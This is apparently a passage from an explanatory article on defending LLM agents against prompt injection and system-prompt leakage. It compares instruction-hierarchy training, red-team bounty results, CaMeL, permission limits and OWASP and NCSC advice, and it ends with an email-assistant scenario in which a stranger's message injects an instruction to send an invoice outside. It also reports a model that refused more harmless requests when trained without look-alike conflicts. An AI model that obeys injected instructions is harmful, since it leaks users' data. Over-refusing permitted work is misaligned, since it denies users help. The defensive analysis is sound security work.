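OpenAI deployed an early version in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues tried a simple attack on it, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and this succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run their stronger attacks, which require access to the model's weights.

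Guo and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. For each task, a second model wrote a lower-priority message that conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then checked whether the reply obeyed the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks only looked like conflicts, such as a request for a password that the system message had declared public. When trained without these tasks, the model refused far more harmless requests.

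To test the result, 127 people attacked the models and revised their messages as they went. They could share a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type.

| Model | Assignments in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per assignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with a second check on each reply | 7.1% | 43 |

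This is better evidence than a test with a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers could adapt and had a reason to keep trying. But the tasks were the same kinds used in training, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a word. On an internal set of injections against agents, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 0%, but on a public benchmark it fell only from 12% to 9%. When Guo and colleagues trained another model specifically to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

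Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. The share of conversations in which a judge preferred the model to OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users liked its style fell from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues do not report the effect on completed agent tasks, so the decline is hard to compare with Meta-SecAlign's.

Four ranks may also be too few for an agent that reads mail from a manager, a colleague and a stranger. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests 13 models on conflicts with many more levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right answer 42.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 39.4% of the time, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. These figures measure how well models resolve conflicting instructions, not attack success rates. They suggest that models have learned the particular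 ranking used in their training better than the general idea of rank.

The ranking also helps only if the model correctly identifies which role a text came from. An attacker can target this step by imitating a user's style or forging a role marker, and a plugin that accepts forged system messages gives the attacker's text the highest rank.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. That model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the calls. A second model reads the outside text and picks out values for the program, such as a date or an address, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

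The planning model writes the plan without reading the injected instruction, so the instruction can't change the plan, even if the attacker knows the template or can forge a role marker perfectly. The injection can still corrupt the values that the second model extracts, and the rules on tool calls are meant to limit the damage.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with their attacker who revises each text up to six times:

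| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agents completed 25 to 40 percentage points fewer tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL also had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Some of this loss is hard to avoid. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the program without reading the list, which is outside text.

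Weaker models also struggle to write the programs, so the drop in task completion may shrink as models improve. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives a task completion rate of 48% for CaMeL, against about 73% for an undefended agent, and attributes the difference to the code writing and the strict isolation. AgentArmor is a competing design that lets the agent work normally and checks the record of its actions for suspicious data flows. Its developers report that it completed 72% of tasks and cut attack success from 28% to 4%. However, when a user tells the agent to carry out the instructions in a text, AgentArmor treats that text as trusted by default.

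CaMeL's protection also depends on the quality of its rules and of the software that applies them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data can go.

A simpler approach is to remove tools or limit their permissions. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay an attacker, even if an injection fools it completely. In the *AgentArmor* comparison, an agent with Progent, a system of tool permissions, completed 64% of tasks, a smaller loss in task completion than with CaMeL. But a permission usually allows both good and bad uses of a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if an agent may send email, an injection can use a plausible message to send out private data. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from, while a plain permission only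 determines whether the agent may send email at all.

### What OWASP and the National Cyber Security Centre advise

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It argues that the harm from a leak comes from the developer's decision to put a password in the prompt or to rely on the model to enforce access rules. It recommends keeping credentials out of the prompt and checking permissions in ordinary software. If tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using several agents, each with only the access it needs.

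OWASP also considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions and formatting rules by using the application. The extraction experiments support this for the general content of prompts, but they provide much less evidence about exact separators. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker extracts a prompt and then uses an injection to bypass its rules, so an attacker can at least learn from a leak which rules there are to bypass.

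The list's third edition appeared on 4 August 2026. It again ranks prompt injection first, although relatively few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Akamai reports that the entry on system prompts has been broadened and renamed Hidden Context Exposure.

In a UK National Cyber Security Centre article comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C reaches a similar conclusion by considering the model itself. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fix a language model in the same way, and advises them to plan for injections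 that succeed.

Ordinary software can limit the system's actions, and David C recommends a rule for setting the limits. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the developer would let the stranger do. If the risk is still too high, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

### The case for adding random separators anyway

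None of this advice rules out random separators. David C accepts that marking outside text can make injection harder, and mentions putting it inside XML tags. Supporters of randomization can also point out that Polymorphic Prompt Assembling is quick to add to an existing agent and works with closed models, while CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent and write rules for its tools.

Retraining can be practical for a developer who has the model's weights. Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign's 70B model in seven hours on eight high-end processors. But a developer who rents a closed model can't retrain it this way and has to rely on whatever training the provider has done.

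Randomisation might also hinder attacks that optimise their text against one exact prompt. Pandya and colleagues gave their attacker the whole prompt, which they concede is often unrealistic. An attacker who can't predict the separators would have to find text that works with many of them. That may be harder, but it is possible in principle, since one of the attacks Chen and colleagues used against SecAlign looks for text that works across many prompts. The published tests of random separators used only ready-made attacks, so this would be a useful experiment.

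Evidence is mixed on whether adding simple defences to stronger ones helps. Guo and colleagues added several to their models, including prompt sandwiching, which repeats the instruction. These defences made the original GPT-5-Mini more secure but slightly reduced its capability. On the trained model, they added little security and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. However, the agent tests of Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B also used sandwiching, and Chen and colleagues report that it improves both security and task completion. Neither group tested random separators, so a developer who adds them to a well-trained model should compare results with and without them.

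### An email assistant after its prompt leaks

Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox, read messages and send replies. Its whole system prompt is on a public website, including the separators, the names of the tools and a rule against sending invoices outside the company. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and a reply to Priya, a colleague who wants to know when Thursday's meeting starts. One unread message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the latest invoice to an outside address.

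| Design | What the leak gives the stranger | What the stranger's message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed separators | The string that ends the mail section, and the tool names | Pose as the developer and try to use any tool |
| New separators on every request | The tool names and the general format | Ask without forging a separator, and use any tool if the model complies |
| StruQ or SecAlign | Markers that the filter removes from incoming mail | Usually nothing, unless someone has optimised the text against the model |
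| Trained role priority | The rules that the message has to overcome | Usually nothing, though a persistent attacker may find wording that works |
| CaMeL | The tool names, and perhaps the rules for using them | Supply false facts, but not add a step to the plan |
| No sending while the assistant reads strangers' mail | The tool names | Distort the summary |

With role priority, the rule against sending invoices matters even though the stranger can read it. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, a model ignores a lower-ranking instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Forwarding an invoice doesn't conflict with summarising the mail, so without that rule the formula alone would not make the model ignore the stranger's request. The developer would need another instruction, such as a rule that tool results never carry commands.

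With CaMeL, the plan is to read the mail, summarise it, find the meeting time and send that time to Priya. The stranger can't add the invoice to that plan. But if the assistant finds a false time in the stranger's message, Priya may get the wrong answer. A rule that accepts meeting times only from colleagues would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from answering when the organiser works elsewhere.

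Permission limits need similar care. A developer might let the assistant reply only to people who have written to the user, but the stranger has just done so and could ask the assistant to reply with the invoice. Removing the sending tool prevents this, but the user must then answer Priya themselves. As a compromise, the assistant could draft the reply, and ordinary software could show the user its recipient, text and attachments before sending it. The stranger could still influence the draft, but it would not be sent without the user's approval.
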